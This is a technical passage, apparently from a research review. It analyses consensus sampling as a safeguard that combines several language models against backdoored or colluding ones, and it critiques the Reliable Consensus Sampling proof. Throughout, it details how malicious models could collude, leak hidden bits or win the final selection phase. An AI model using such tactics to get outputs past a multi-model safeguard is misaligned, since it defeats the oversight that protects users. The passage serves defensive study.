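The bound holds even if no one can recognise an unsafe output. A method is R-robust if the inequality holds for every possible set of unsafe outputs. One such set contains all the programs with a certain vulnerability, and another contains all the texts that decode to the 40-bit key. If the safe models produce a text in the second set with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, consensus sampling with R = 4 does so with probability at most about four in a trillion, whatever the malicious models do. The s safest models may differ between sets. For example, one pair may be the least likely to write a vulnerability and another pair the least likely to hide a message.

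Malicious models cannot push low(y) above the average of the safe models, but they can reduce it for good answers by giving those answers a low probability. More rounds then fail, which gives unsafe outputs more chances to be selected. The bound already allows for any manipulation of the unsafe models, although *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticises consensus sampling for becoming highly vulnerable under such manipulation, as well as for abstaining often. In the example, model 3 does the most damage it can by giving A and B a probability of zero, and no other set of probabilities for it would raise the risk above 0.020.

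### Choosing R and s

After R rounds, the probability of abstention is (1 − Z)ᴿ. A higher R makes abstention rarer but loosens the bound:

| R | Abstention | Actual risk | Bound (R × 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.545 | 0.010 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.297 | 0.015 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.088 | 0.020 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.022 | 0.08 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.022 | None |

The actual risk levels off as R grows because the aggregator seldom reaches the later rounds. The risk equals the chance that one round returns something unsafe, multiplied by the average number of rounds run. With R = 4 the average is 2.004 rounds, although the bound uses all four. Without a limit on rounds the average is 1/Z, or 2.198, so the risk also can never exceed 1/Z times the average risk of the s safest models. When the models agree as much as they do here, the user can set R high with little added risk. When Z is very small, nearly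 every round takes place, and each extra round raises the risk by almost the full chance that one round returns something unsafe.

The choice of s has a less predictable effect. With R = 4 and the same three models, the results are:

| s | Z | Abstention | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.961 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 0.455 | 0.088 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.34 |

Setting s = 3 means trusting every model. The average of the three lowest probabilities is then the average of all three, so the aggregator accepts every candidate, and the method is no better than picking a model at random.

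The risk is nearly twice as high with s = 1 as with s = 2, even though assuming only one safe model seems the most cautious choice. The aggregator now uses the lowest probability that any model gives each answer, so any one model can block an answer. Model 3 blocks A and B, which leaves C as the only program that all three models might write. The aggregator abstains 96% of the time and otherwise returns C. The bound still holds, because the risk of 0.039 is less than 4 × 0.01. But the bound limits how often the aggregator returns an unsafe answer, counting the times it abstains. It doesn't limit the share of returned answers that are unsafe, which here is 100%.

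### Why no other rule has a better worst case

Kalai and colleagues prove that no rule abstains less often than consensus sampling at the same risk, if the user judges each rule by its worst case. The worst case has to cover every group of s models and every output, because the user does not know which models are safe or which outputs are unsafe. A rule's worst-case factor is the largest ratio, over all these groups and outputs, between the probability the rule gives to an output and the average probability the group's models give to it.

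No rule that always answers can have a worst-case factor below 1/Z. Consensus sampling with no limit on the rounds has exactly this factor. It gives each output y the probability low(y) / Z, and these probabilities add up to 1 because the values of low(y) add up to Z. The probabilities of any other rule that always answers also add up to 1, so that rule must give at least one output y a higher probability than low(y) / Z. This y may be unsafe, and the s models that give it the lowest probabilities may be the safe ones. Their average probability for y is low(y), so the other rule's worst-case factor is greater than 1/Z.

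The median distribution can be safer than consensus sampling in a particular case but riskier in the worst case. In the example, the median returns C with probability 0.011, while consensus sampling without a limit on rounds returns it with probability 0.022, so the median is better if model 3 is malicious. But the user doesn't know which model is malicious. If it is model 1, and A is the flawed program, models 2 and 3 have an average risk of 0.20. The median returns A with probability 0.444, which is 2.222 times that average, while consensus sampling returns it with probability 0.440, or 2.198 times. The difference is small, but it is in the direction the theorem requires.

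A rule that answers with probability w has a worst-case factor of at least w/Z, so abstaining more often allows a proportionally lower factor. Consensus sampling reaches this minimum for every value of R. With R = 4, for example, it answers with probability 0.912 and has a factor of 0.912 / 0.455 = 2.004. No rule can have a lower factor than consensus sampling without abstaining more often.

The limit matters most when the models seldom agree. If a round succeeds only once in a million attempts, any rule that always answers has a worst-case factor of at least a million. If Z is zero, which happens when every possible output has probability zero under at least s models, no finite factor is possible and the only safe rule is to always abstain. The limit does not apply to users with additional information, so someone who trusts one developer more than another, or who can test the returned program,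 may do better than the worst case.

### What the user has to assume

The inequality is true for any value of s, but it is useful only if the s safest models have a low risk. The algorithm does not verify that they do, and Kalai and colleagues offer no method for training such models or for finding out how many there are. The proof also requires the models to report their probabilities truthfully.

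Even with the right s, the bound is a multiple of the safe models' risk, so it is useful only if that risk is very small. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safety training, may have about a 5% chance of working on today's models. A factor of 10 would raise the bound to 50%, which is too high to be a useful guarantee. They see the method as suited to harms that an aligned model would almost never cause by accident, such as hidden messages and certain kinds of unsafe code.

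The guarantee also applies to one prompt at a time. The safe models can therefore differ from prompt to prompt, but the risks add up. If the safe models have a risk of one in a billion per prompt and R is 4, a million prompts carry a total risk of up to 0.4%. With the figures from the example, the user would probably receive C at least once within 35 requests. A malicious model could also spread a hidden message over many answers. Kalai and colleagues leave open how to extend the method to agents, whose later prompts depend on their earlier outputs.

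The definition of risk does not cover some harms. If a system that screens job applications favours one group over another, each decision may look acceptable even though the overall pattern is harmful. There is then no set of unsafe outputs for the bound to apply to.

### Backdoors and jailbreaks

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour built into a model during training and set off by a trigger in the prompt. The aggregator sends the same prompt to every model, but only a model with the backdoor responds to the trigger. Model 3 in the example could have a backdoor that makes it write C, the flawed program, whenever the trigger appears. The user's risk is then 0.020, even though model 3 is certain to write C. To defeat the guarantee, an attacker would have to build compatible backdoors into more than *a* of the models, which would probably mean infiltrating several developers or corrupting data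 that they all use.

A jailbreak requires no access to training, and the aggregator sends it to every model. Suppose a jailbreak also works on model 2, which now gives A and B a probability of 0.1 each and C a probability of 0.8. The two lowest probabilities for C are 0.01 and 0.8, with an average of 0.405. Z is 0.505, and the risk over four rounds rises from 0.020 to 0.754. The bound is now 4 × 0.405 = 1.62, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. The theorem is still valid, but its assumption that two models are safe no longer holds because two of the three are compromised.

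If two jailbroken models give harmful instructions in completely different words, each will assign a low probability to the other's output, and the aggregator will mostly reject both. But the user cannot rely on this, because an attacker can ask for a short answer or dictate the format, which makes the models' output distributions more similar.

Consensus sampling's resistance to real jailbreaks therefore depends on how many models the same prompt can jailbreak. The research organisation FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that two withstood the attacks and that the other two were each broken for less than $300. The test found "universal" jailbreaks for the two weaker models, but *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) defines these as attacks that succeed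 on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, not ones that succeed on every model.

These uneven results are fairly encouraging, because consensus sampling needs only some of its models to resist an attack. If a user had combined these four models with s = 2, the two that resisted would have kept the bound low against the attacks in the test. With s = 3, any prompt that broke both weaker models would have left only two safe models, one fewer than required. FAR.AI counted jailbreaks separately for each model, so we can't tell from its counts how many prompts would have broken both.

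## Overlap between models and how often consensus sampling abstains

The risk bound for consensus sampling holds even if the models never agree, because the aggregator then always abstains. How often a user gets an answer depends on Z, the probability that a round accepts a candidate. Z depends mainly on how much the safe models' output distributions overlap.

### Overlap and the abstention theorem

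The overlap of two models is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the lower of the two probabilities they assign. In the example of the three programs, the lower probabilities for models 1 and 2 are 0.40 for A, 0.49 for B and 0.01 for C, which gives an overlap of 0.90. The overlap of two models equals one minus their total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of outputs.

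The overlap of a larger group is calculated from the lowest probability that any member gives each output, so adding a model can lower the overlap but never raise it.

Kalai and colleagues prove that if a majority of the models are safe, the probability of abstention is at most

(1 − D/s)ᴿ

where D is the largest overlap of any group of a + 1 safe models. With three models, two of them safe, D is simply the overlap of the two safe ones. With five models, four of them safe, D is the overlap of the most similar pair among the four.

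The proof uses the fact that a group of a + 1 models leaves out only s − 1 of the k models. For any output y, the s lowest probabilities come from s different models, so at least one of those models is in the group. The highest of these s probabilities is therefore at least the group's lowest probability. The average of the s probabilities is at least 1/s of the highest, even if the others are all zero. Summing over all outputs gives Z ≥ D/s.

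The safe majority is necessary because without it there are fewer than a + 1 safe models, too few to form such a group. The malicious models can then give every sound answer a probability of zero. This makes all s of the lowest probabilities zero, so the aggregator never accepts a sound answer.

For the three programs, the theorem gives Z ≥ 0.90 / 2 = 0.45, and the actual value is 0.455. The difference comes from program C, to which the malicious model gives a high probability instead of zero. Over four rounds, the theorem limits the probability of abstention to 0.55⁴ = 0.092, and the actual probability is 0.088. The bound is looser when there are many similar safe models. If four of five models are safe and identical, it guarantees only Z ≥ 0.25, but Z is at least 0.75 because the malicious model can contribute only one zero to the four lowest probabilities.

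### Why long answers are a problem

Small differences between models can build up over a long text. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, point out that total variation distance does not split into contributions from each token, so the overlap of two models on whole texts is hard to work out from their next-token probabilities. The Bhattacharyya coefficient is easier to use. For two distributions p and q, it is

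BC = Σ √(p(y) × q(y))

where the sum runs over all outcomes y. It is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that share no outcomes. The overlap can never exceed it, because √(p × q) is at least as large as the lower of p and q. If the tokens in a text are independent, the coefficient for the text is the product of the coefficients for its tokens. Balsubramani (2026), in *Information from coincidences*, proves an equivalent rule for any number of distributions.

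Suppose one model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and another with probabilities of 0.64 and 0.36. The coefficient is √0.32 + √0.18 ≈ 0.99, so two models can differ noticeably and still have a coefficient this high. If every token in a text has a coefficient of 0.99 and the tokens are independent, the overlap after 500 tokens is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0066.

If these two models are the safe ones among three, and the third shares no outputs with them, Z is half the overlap, or at most 0.0033. The aggregator then needs at least about 700 rounds to bring abstention below 10%.

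| Length in tokens | Highest possible overlap | Fewest rounds for abstention below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 4 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 7 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 12 |
| 500 | 0.0066 | about 700 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | about 107,000 |

With R = 700, the bound on risk is 700 times the average risk of the safe models. The worst-case factor is about 270, but no other rule that answers 90% of the time can achieve a lower one. Whether such a large factor is acceptable depends on the harm. If the safe models write a text that decodes to a particular 40-bit key with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, a factor of 700 keeps the risk below one in a billion. But if they write vulnerable code once in a thousand attempts, the bound is 70%.

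Kalai and colleagues also express this in bits of information. The algorithm's results are the same as if the safe models had written R candidates and the malicious models could influence only which one was returned, or whether the algorithm abstained. Those are R + 1 possible outcomes, so the malicious models can pass on at most log₂(R + 1) bits per answer, which is 2.3 bits for R = 4 and 9.5 bits for R = 700.

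The length calculation is idealised because tokens in real text are not independent. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the overlap may shrink less in real text because a good model tends to continue with whatever convention the text already uses. Suppose the two tokens above are single and double quotation marks. If each model chose afresh every time, 500 quotation marks would reduce the overlap to almost nothing. If both models instead keep to the first choice and agree on everything else, the overlap stays at 0.5 + 0.36 = 0.86 however long the text is.

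### How much real models overlap

Vyas and colleagues trained pairs of small language models on separate halves of a collection of web text and compared their next-token probabilities after random excerpts. Their results correspond to a typical single-token overlap of about 0.70 for models with 125 million parameters and 0.85 for models with 350 million. For the larger pair, the average Bhattacharyya coefficient was between 0.96 and 0.98, below the 0.99 used in the length calculation. But the models were tiny by current standards, and the larger pair agreed more, so these figures may understate the overlap of today's models.

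Published measurements of overlap between current models are scarce. Balsubramani compares next-token distributions, but the models are GPT-2 and Pythia, which are small and old, and the distributions come from different prompts. Price and colleagues compare two programs that run the same model, Qwen3-0.6B. Their approach would also work for two different models. The first model writes a set of texts, both models score them, and the user divides the second model's probability for each text by the first model's. The average of these ratios, with any ratio above 1 counted as 1, estimates the overlap. A few hundred texts are enough for a rough figure, but distinguishing an overlap of 0.0066 from zero could take thousands.

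More data exist on agreement about short answers. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families answered mathematics questions directly. They were unanimous on 93.5% of the questions in GSM8K, 85% in MATH-500, 53.4% in OlympiadBench and 33.3% in AIME-2024. The last two benchmarks use questions from difficult competitions. If models answer independently, the chance that they all give the same answer cannot exceed their overlap, so these rates are conservative estimates of the average overlap. But they apply only to final answers, and complete written solutions would overlap much less.

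### Two tests of the algorithm

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on strings of 64 bits and on images. Neither test used two different language models.

In the test on strings, one safe source chose every bit at random, and the other made each bit a 1 with probability 0.52. An unsafe source hid a message of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 bits at positions determined by a secret key and chose the remaining bits at random. Any string with the message in those positions counted as unsafe. The researchers ran 20,000 trials for each message length and each R from 1 to 5. Longer messages appeared in the output less often, and more rounds reduced abstention, as the theory predicts.

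The design is simple enough that the expected results can be calculated. The two safe sources have an overlap of about 0.87. With a 16-bit message, the aggregator should abstain about 56% of the time after one round and 6% after five. Over five rounds it should return the message about three times in 100,000, compared with one time in three for a source picked at random. The method doesn't help with a one-bit message. The safe sources produce the right bit half the time by chance, and five rounds of consensus sampling return it about 70% of the time, slightly more often than a source picked at random. This is because the unsafe source assigns zero probability to every string with the wrong bit, so the aggregator rejects many of those strings.

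The image test used Janus-Pro-7B, an openly available model that generates images as sequences of tokens. For each of 30 prompts, such as "a lighthouse during a storm", two sources generated ordinary images. A third used a published steganographic scheme to hide a fictitious 20-digit card number, and a decoder recovered the number from all 150 images that this source produced. The aggregator used k = 3 and s = 2:

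| R | Abstention | 95% interval | Predicted abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 20–56% | 50% |
| 2 | 23% | 10–42% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 2–27% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 0% | 0–12% | 6.25% |

The predictions follow from Z = 0.5, which holds because the two ordinary sources had identical distributions and the third shared almost nothing with them. The aggregator never returned an image with a hidden number, but with only 30 prompts, the 95% interval for this rate extends to 12%. A source picked at random would return such an image a third of the time.

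Kalai and colleagues call this test a sanity check because the attack was deliberately simple. For a given prompt, sample number and key, the steganographic source always produced the same image, so it gave that image a probability of 1 and every other image zero. The ordinary sources gave that image an extremely low probability, so the aggregator was almost certain to reject it. The test shows that the algorithm works on real image probabilities, but it doesn't measure whether different models overlap enough, because both ordinary sources were the same model.

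### Ways to increase overlap

Models from separate developers are less likely to share a flaw, but they are also likely to overlap less. One could instead run copies of a single model with different standing instructions, each meant to prevent a different kind of harm. The copies would probably overlap a lot, but they would all share any backdoor in the model.

Short or constrained answers are the easiest remedy. On a yes-or-no question, models that agree also overlap, and a chemical formula can be written correctly in only a few ways. A user could also split a long answer into short pieces, but this weakens the protection against hidden messages. Suppose the aggregator splits the 500-token text from the length calculation into ten 50-token pieces. It needs 13 rounds per piece to keep the total chance of abstention below 10%, which is far less work than 700 rounds on the whole text. But malicious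 models can then pass on up to 3.8 bits in each piece, or 38 bits in total, instead of 9.5.

For longer answers, Kalai and colleagues suggest steering all the models towards a canonical distribution, a common set of probabilities for each prompt. This distribution could come from a small model that is too weak to plant undetectable flaws. Each large model would write a short hint, from which the small model would write the answer. The distributions that the aggregator compares would differ only because of the hints. If a malicious hint led to a vulnerable program, that program would still have a low probability under the honest hints, and the aggregator would usually reject it.

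The large models could also check whether the small model's answer is valid. If they reject it, the aggregator draws another, and the risk bound still holds. For a mathematical proof, the canonical distribution could be the small model's own distribution restricted to valid proofs, although the small model might almost never find a valid proof unaided. Developers could also train large models to stay close to the small one. Kalai and colleagues did not test any of these ideas, and it is unclear how much of the large models' ability these methods would preserve.

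Another option is to accept candidates more readily. With a slack parameter L, the aggregator multiplies the usual acceptance probability by 2ᴸ, up to a maximum of 1. The bound on risk also grows by a factor of 2ᴸ, and malicious models can pass on L more bits. For the three programs, one round with L = 1 has the same bound as two ordinary rounds:

| | Abstention | Actual risk | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
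| Two rounds, no slack | 0.297 | 0.015 | 0.02 |
| One round, L = 1 | 0.320 | 0.020 | 0.02 |

Slack does slightly worse on both abstention and risk, but it needs only one candidate. It reduces the number of candidates needed much more for long texts, where L = 8 multiplies a very small acceptance probability by 256. Kalai and colleagues argue that the worst-case bound may be too pessimistic here, because an attacker who does not know the safe models' distributions would find it hard to write outputs that are also likely under those distributions.

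Vyas and colleagues had already used a slack of 500 bits on image models, some of which had memorised two particular pictures. Their filter rejected 3.5% of the images, and none of the 2,000 it let through was a copy of either picture. The slack allows a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰, but copying remains very unlikely because they estimate that a model that had never seen a particular picture would reproduce it exactly with a probability of only about 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰. The card number in the Janus test takes up only 67 bits, so a guarantee against leaking it would require a much smaller slack. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* proposes a variant that is meant never to abstain.

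### From CP-Δ to CP-Fuse

Earlier work on copyright also had difficulty with long texts. Vyas and colleagues' algorithm, CP-Δ, is impractical for whole texts, so in their language experiments they applied it one token at a time, taking the lower of the two models' probabilities for each token and rescaling the results. Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024) show in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion* that this version can still reproduce memorised text.

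Suppose that model 1 has memorised a passage of 100 tokens and gives each correct token a probability of 0.99. Model 2 was not trained on the passage, but the language is predictable enough that it gives each correct token a probability of 0.5. The lower of the two models' probabilities is then 0.5 for the correct token, and the lower probabilities for all other tokens add up to at most 0.01. After rescaling, CP-Δ gives each correct token a probability of at least 0.98, so it reproduces the whole passage at least 14% of the time. Model 2 alone would do so with a probability of 0.5¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰.

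CP-Fuse, the correction by Abad and colleagues, weights the two models according to the text so far. If that text is much more probable under one model, CP-Fuse gives more weight to the other when choosing the next token, and may use only the other. A memorised passage soon becomes far more probable under the model that memorised it, so CP-Fuse then relies mainly or entirely on the other model.

The researchers tested this on pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. They trained each model for 50 passes over its own 3,000 examples so that it would memorise them. For Python code, the longest exact copies averaged about 1,400 characters for the original models, 280 for token-by-token CP-Δ and 70 for CP-Fuse. The combined model solved about as many programming problems as the originals.

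Kalai and colleagues see this as a precedent for making their own method practical. But CP-Fuse assumes that the models memorised text by accident. A malicious model could exploit its balancing rule by giving the early part of an honest answer a very low probability. CP-Fuse would then favour that model, which could write the rest of the answer. CP-Fuse avoids abstention, but it has no bound on risk that holds against malicious models.

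### Getting usable probabilities

Even when models overlap well, consensus sampling works only if the aggregator can score their outputs. Price and colleagues note that many services return next-token probabilities. If a service returns only text, samples are a poor substitute for these probabilities. For texts of 500 tokens with 20 possible tokens at each step, their method for estimating overlap from samples needs roughly 10,000 times as many queries as their method for full probabilities.

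Services also commonly let users limit generation to the most likely tokens. If a model can choose only from its top 20 at each step, any text that contains a token outside that list has zero probability. If one in a thousand of another model's tokens falls outside the list, 39% of that model's 500-token texts have zero probability under the first model, including many good ones.

The same weights can also produce slightly different probabilities from one query to the next. Price and colleagues found that some GPU routines gave identical results when a query ran alone, but not when the server processed it alongside other requests. Independent errors of 1% per token would add up to about 22% over 500 tokens. An error of that size hardly matters if two models' probabilities for a text differ a thousandfold, but it can change the decision when the probabilities are close.

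Mismatched vocabularies also cause problems. Of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary, 24,184 also appear in Mistral's, 13,324 in GPT-4o's and only 9,651 in Llama 3's, according to *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025). Consensus sampling handles this better than CoRE because it compares whole texts, which each model can score using its own tokens. However, a model can often produce the same text from several token sequences, and a scoring pass normally covers only the standard one. The aggregator can keep sampling and scoring consistent by discarding any candidate that a model wrote with a non-standard sequence.

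Hidden reasoning is a harder problem. A model can reach the same answer through many reasoning traces, so the answer's exact probability is a sum over all of them:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(trace | prompt) × p(answer | prompt, trace)

No one can compute this sum for a long trace, and a provider may not reveal the trace at all. Vyas and colleagues faced the same problem with image models that refine random noise in many steps, since many sequences of steps can lead to the same image. They scored the whole sequence instead, which gives a bound that also covers the finished image but is looser. For language models, scoring the trace together with the answer would make the scored text much longer and reduce the overlap between models.

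For short answers, the aggregator could sample several traces from each model and average the answer's probability over them. This is unlikely to work for a long program, because each trace may make only its own version of the program probable. The aggregator could also add one trace to every model's prompt before the models score the answer. The scores would then be exact, but a malicious model that wrote the trace could influence all the others.

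## Reliable Consensus Sampling: always returning an answer

Consensus sampling abstains if R rounds pass without an accepted candidate, which could happen nearly every time for long answers. Reliable Consensus Sampling (RCS) runs the same rounds but returns one of the rejected candidates if they all fail. Yu Cui and colleagues, who proposed it in December 2025 in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, claim that it never abstains, tolerates collusion better than the original, and still has a provable bound on risk. The first claim is true by construction, but the proof of the bound has a serious gap.

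### The final phase

In each round, the aggregator calculates a candidate's acceptance probability as before, dividing the average of its s lowest probabilities by the average of all k. If it rejects the candidate, it now records the text and this figure. After R rejections it enters a final phase:

1. It keeps the candidates with the highest acceptance probabilities. It keeps s of them, or all R if R is smaller than s.
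2. For each one, it adds up the k − s highest probabilities that the models gave it.
3. It returns the candidate with the largest sum.

The aggregator already has all these probabilities, so the final phase requires no further generation or scoring.

Cui and colleagues chose this sum to stop malicious models from blocking good answers. In the original algorithm, a malicious model can lower the average of the s lowest probabilities by giving an honest answer a probability of zero. The sum in the final phase leaves out the s lowest values, so the zero has no effect. But the sum gives full weight to the highest values, which the original algorithm discounts because a malicious model can inflate them.

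In the earlier example with three programs, two of the three models are safe, so k − s = 1 and the sum is the highest probability that any model gives a program. This is 0.50 for A, 0.59 for B and 1 for C, the flawed program. C therefore wins whenever it is one of the two candidates that the aggregator keeps.

With R = 4, all four rounds fail 8.8% of the time. About 61% of the rejected candidates are C, because the aggregator turns C down almost every time the malicious model proposes it. In 48% of these failures, at least three of the four candidates are C, so C takes at least one of the two places and wins. (This counts repeated candidates separately.) The final phase adds 0.043 to the original risk of 0.020:

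| R | Abstention, original | Risk, original | Risk, RCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.545 | 0.010 | 0.340 |
| 2 | 0.297 | 0.015 | 0.266 |
| 3 | 0.162 | 0.018 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.088 | 0.020 | 0.063 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.022 | 0.023 |

With R = 1, RCS returns the first candidate, accepted or not, which is the same as picking a model at random. With R = 8, RCS reaches the final phase so rarely that it hardly matters. But a user who always wants an answer could also run the original algorithm without a limit on rounds, which in this example would take 2.2 rounds on average and have a risk of 0.022. RCS has the advantage of always stopping after R rounds. This is valuable when the models seldom agree, but then nearly every request reaches the final phase.

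### Anti-collusion and half-resilience

Cui and colleagues list five properties that a group of models should have, including safety, liveness and termination. Safety means that if a majority of the models are safe, the risk is at most k times the average risk of the safe models, plus a negligible amount. Liveness has its usual meaning, although the answer the system delivers may be risky. Termination means that the algorithm finishes in finite time.

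The other two, anti-collusion and half-resilience, are less familiar. Anti-collusion requires the group to tolerate arbitrary behaviour from up to *a* Byzantine models, which can report any probabilities. Whether they give unsafe answers high or low probabilities "should not significantly affect" the safety of the result. Half-resilience covers the case where some safe models later become unsafe, so that safe models no longer form a majority. Cui and colleagues focus on exactly half being unsafe. They drop the theoretical guarantees there and require only that the system remain robust in practice and avoid catastrophic failure.

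Neither definition gives a numerical threshold for a significant effect or a catastrophic failure, so a proof can't establish either property. The evidence for them has to come from experiments and depends on which attacks the researchers simulate.

The paper's theoretical argument is that colluders can lower a safe answer's acceptance probability relative to that of an unsafe answer by giving the safe answer a very low probability. This is correct and explains why the original algorithm abstains more often under attack, but the original risk bound still holds.

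### The gap in the proof

Cui and colleagues first show that the risk of RCS is at most

R × μ + (1 − Z)ᴿ × ρ

where μ is the average risk of the safe models and ρ is the probability that the final phase returns something unsafe. The first term is the original bound. The second is the probability of reaching the final phase multiplied by the risk once there. Up to this point the argument is sound.

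They then treat the second term as negligible, which in cryptography means that it shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of a security parameter. The designer can raise this parameter to make a system safer. R grows with the security parameter, so they reason that (1 − Z)ᴿ shrinks exponentially, since Z is above zero. This leaves R × μ, which is at most k × μ because they also limit R to k.

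This would work if Z stayed the same as R grew. But with R limited to k, more rounds require more models, and Z can fall as the group grows. Suppose that the safe models are identical, never write anything unsafe, and outnumber the colluders by one. This is about as favourable as a bare majority can be. If the colluders give every honest answer a probability of zero, the s lowest probabilities for that answer are s − 1 zeros and one honest value. Z is then 1/s. Even with the maximum of R = k = 2s − 1 rounds, the probability of reaching the final phase is

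(1 − 1/s)²ˢ⁻¹

which is 12.5% for three models and approaches 13.5% for large groups. It never becomes negligible, and fewer rounds make it higher.

If the colluder always writes the same text, then with three models and three rounds the final phase returns that text 74% of the time. Overall, the user receives it in 9% of requests. The claimed bound is three times the risk of the safe models. That risk is zero here, so the bound is also zero. The original algorithm would never return the text.

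The result also conflicts with the 1/Z bound of Kalai and colleagues, the lowest worst-case factor possible for a rule that always answers. Z is 0.5 in this case, so the bound is 2, and only the original algorithm with unlimited rounds reaches it. RCS has no finite factor here, because it can return a text that every safe model assigns zero probability.

Long texts cause the same problem even when no colluders block answers. For the 500-token texts in the earlier calculation, Z was at most 0.0033. Reducing the probability of reaching the final phase to 0.1% would take about 2,100 rounds, and because R must not exceed k, it would also take about 2,100 models.

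Cui and colleagues published the work again in July 2026 in the *Findings* of ACL, a computational linguistics conference. The conference abstract makes the same claims and adds a link to the code. The 2026 revision of the original consensus sampling paper does not cite RCS, and there seems to be no published reply to the proof.

### How colluders can win the final phase

The final phase scores each candidate by adding up its k − s highest probabilities, and up to k − s models may collude. If they all give the same flawed text a probability close to 1, its score is close to k − s, the highest possible value. An honest program of 500 tokens may have a probability of around 10⁻⁴⁹ under every model. If the aggregator keeps the flawed text as a candidate, it will beat any honest program of that length.

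The first step of the final phase offers some protection. A text that only the colluders favour has a very low acceptance probability, so s better-supported candidates would push it out. But there are only R candidates, and if R is no larger than s, the aggregator keeps them all. The colluders then need only one of their texts among the R candidates. R can easily be this small with the settings that Cui and colleagues use, in which the number of models is a multiple of R plus a constant and s is just over half the number of models. If the multiple is two or more, R is always smaller than s.

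If R is larger than s, colluders may have to use a less extreme strategy, such as spreading their probability over several flawed texts to which the honest models also give fairly high probability. This raises each text's acceptance probability but lowers its final score, so the colluders have to balance the two. They can do this when the honest models seldom agree, because the honest candidates then also have low acceptance probabilities.

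In the three-program example, the final score raises the risk. The risk over four rounds is 0.063, but it would be 0.032 if the aggregator simply returned the rejected candidate with the highest acceptance probability. Even this simpler rule would not restore the bound, because all four candidates may come from the malicious model.

### The experiment

Cui and colleagues tested both algorithms on simulated groups of models. They built the safe models' distributions from the outputs of three models: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, which its developers trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. The prompts came from HarmBench and AdvBench, two collections of harmful requests that researchers use to test safeguards. To simulate Byzantine models, the researchers perturbed the safe distributions. They repeated the experiments 8,000 times and averaged the results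 over different group sizes and values of R:

| Setting | Method | Safe rate | Abstention | Latency (no unit given) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe majority | Original | 20.39% | 71.79% | 22.60 |
| Safe majority | RCS | 82.88% | 0% | 24.26 |
| Half unsafe | Original | 15.83% | 72.52% | 26.73 |
| Half unsafe | RCS | 81.49% | 0% | 22.21 |
| Collusion | Original | 1.45% | 82.95% | 21.43 |
| Collusion | RCS | 67.90% | 0% | 18.42 |

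The latency figures support only a rough comparison. Neither the published table nor the text gives a unit. RCS does everything the original does and sometimes runs an extra phase, so it cannot be 14% faster under collusion. The difference probably comes from the simulation or random variation. The claim that the final phase adds little time is plausible, because that phase only sorts and adds numbers the aggregator already has.

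"Safe rate" is the share of all requests for which the returned answer came from a safe model. Nobody judged whether the answers themselves were safe, although a safe model occasionally writes something harmful and a malicious model may write something harmless. Consensus sampling is designed to accept a malicious model's text if the safe models would have been about as likely to write it, but such text counts as a failure under this measure. Every abstention also counts as a failure, which accounts for most of the difference between the two methods.

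Subtracting the safe rate and the abstention rate from 100% gives the share of requests answered by an unsafe model. The figures below are arithmetic from the published table. Cui and colleagues do not report them:

| Setting | Unsafe source, share of all requests: original / RCS | Unsafe source, share of answers delivered: original / RCS |
|---|---|---|
| Safe majority | 7.8% / 17.1% | 27.7% / 17.1% |
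| Half unsafe | 11.7% / 18.5% | 42.4% / 18.5% |
| Collusion | 15.6% / 32.1% | 91.5% / 32.1% |

For a user who can accept an abstention, the relevant measure is the share of all requests that get an answer from an unsafe model. If the aggregator returns no program, for example, the user may be able to write one or ask a colleague. The original method does better on this measure in all three settings, and under collusion RCS returns twice as many answers from unsafe models.

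RCS is clearly better for someone who has to act on whatever the system returns, because a smaller share of its delivered answers comes from unsafe models. Under collusion, the original algorithm delivers so few honest answers that more than nine in ten of its answers come from colluders. A user who always needs an answer could run the original and pick a model at random whenever it abstains. With half the models unsafe, this would return an unsafe model's answer 48% of the time, compared with 18.5% for RCS. RCS is therefore considerably better than this crude fallback, at least against the attacks in this simulation.

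The same table also gives an estimate of the term that the proof drops. Both methods run identical rounds before the final phase, so the extra answers that RCS returns from unsafe models should come from that phase. These make up 9.3% of requests with a safe majority, 6.9% with half the models unsafe, and 16.5% under collusion. These shares are far from negligible, although they include all answers from unsafe models, whether harmful or not. The original algorithm abstained in 72% to 83% of runs, so RCS would have entered its final phase in about the same share.

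Under collusion, about 80% of the answers from the final phase came from safe models. That share is surprisingly high if colluders can win the phase by giving their own texts high probabilities, so the simulated colluders probably did not try this. Cui and colleagues do not explain how the colluders chose their probabilities, but in their analysis of collusion, the colluders give safe answers low probabilities, a tactic aimed at the original algorithm. A fair test would let the attackers adapt to the final score.

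Cui and colleagues also found that, for a fixed number of models, the safe rate often peaked at a moderate number of rounds, in one case under collusion at R = 9. They leave the reason open. A plausible one is that few rounds give the final phase few candidates to choose from, while many rounds make the aggregator more likely to accept a colluder's text before that phase.

### The coin-flip variant

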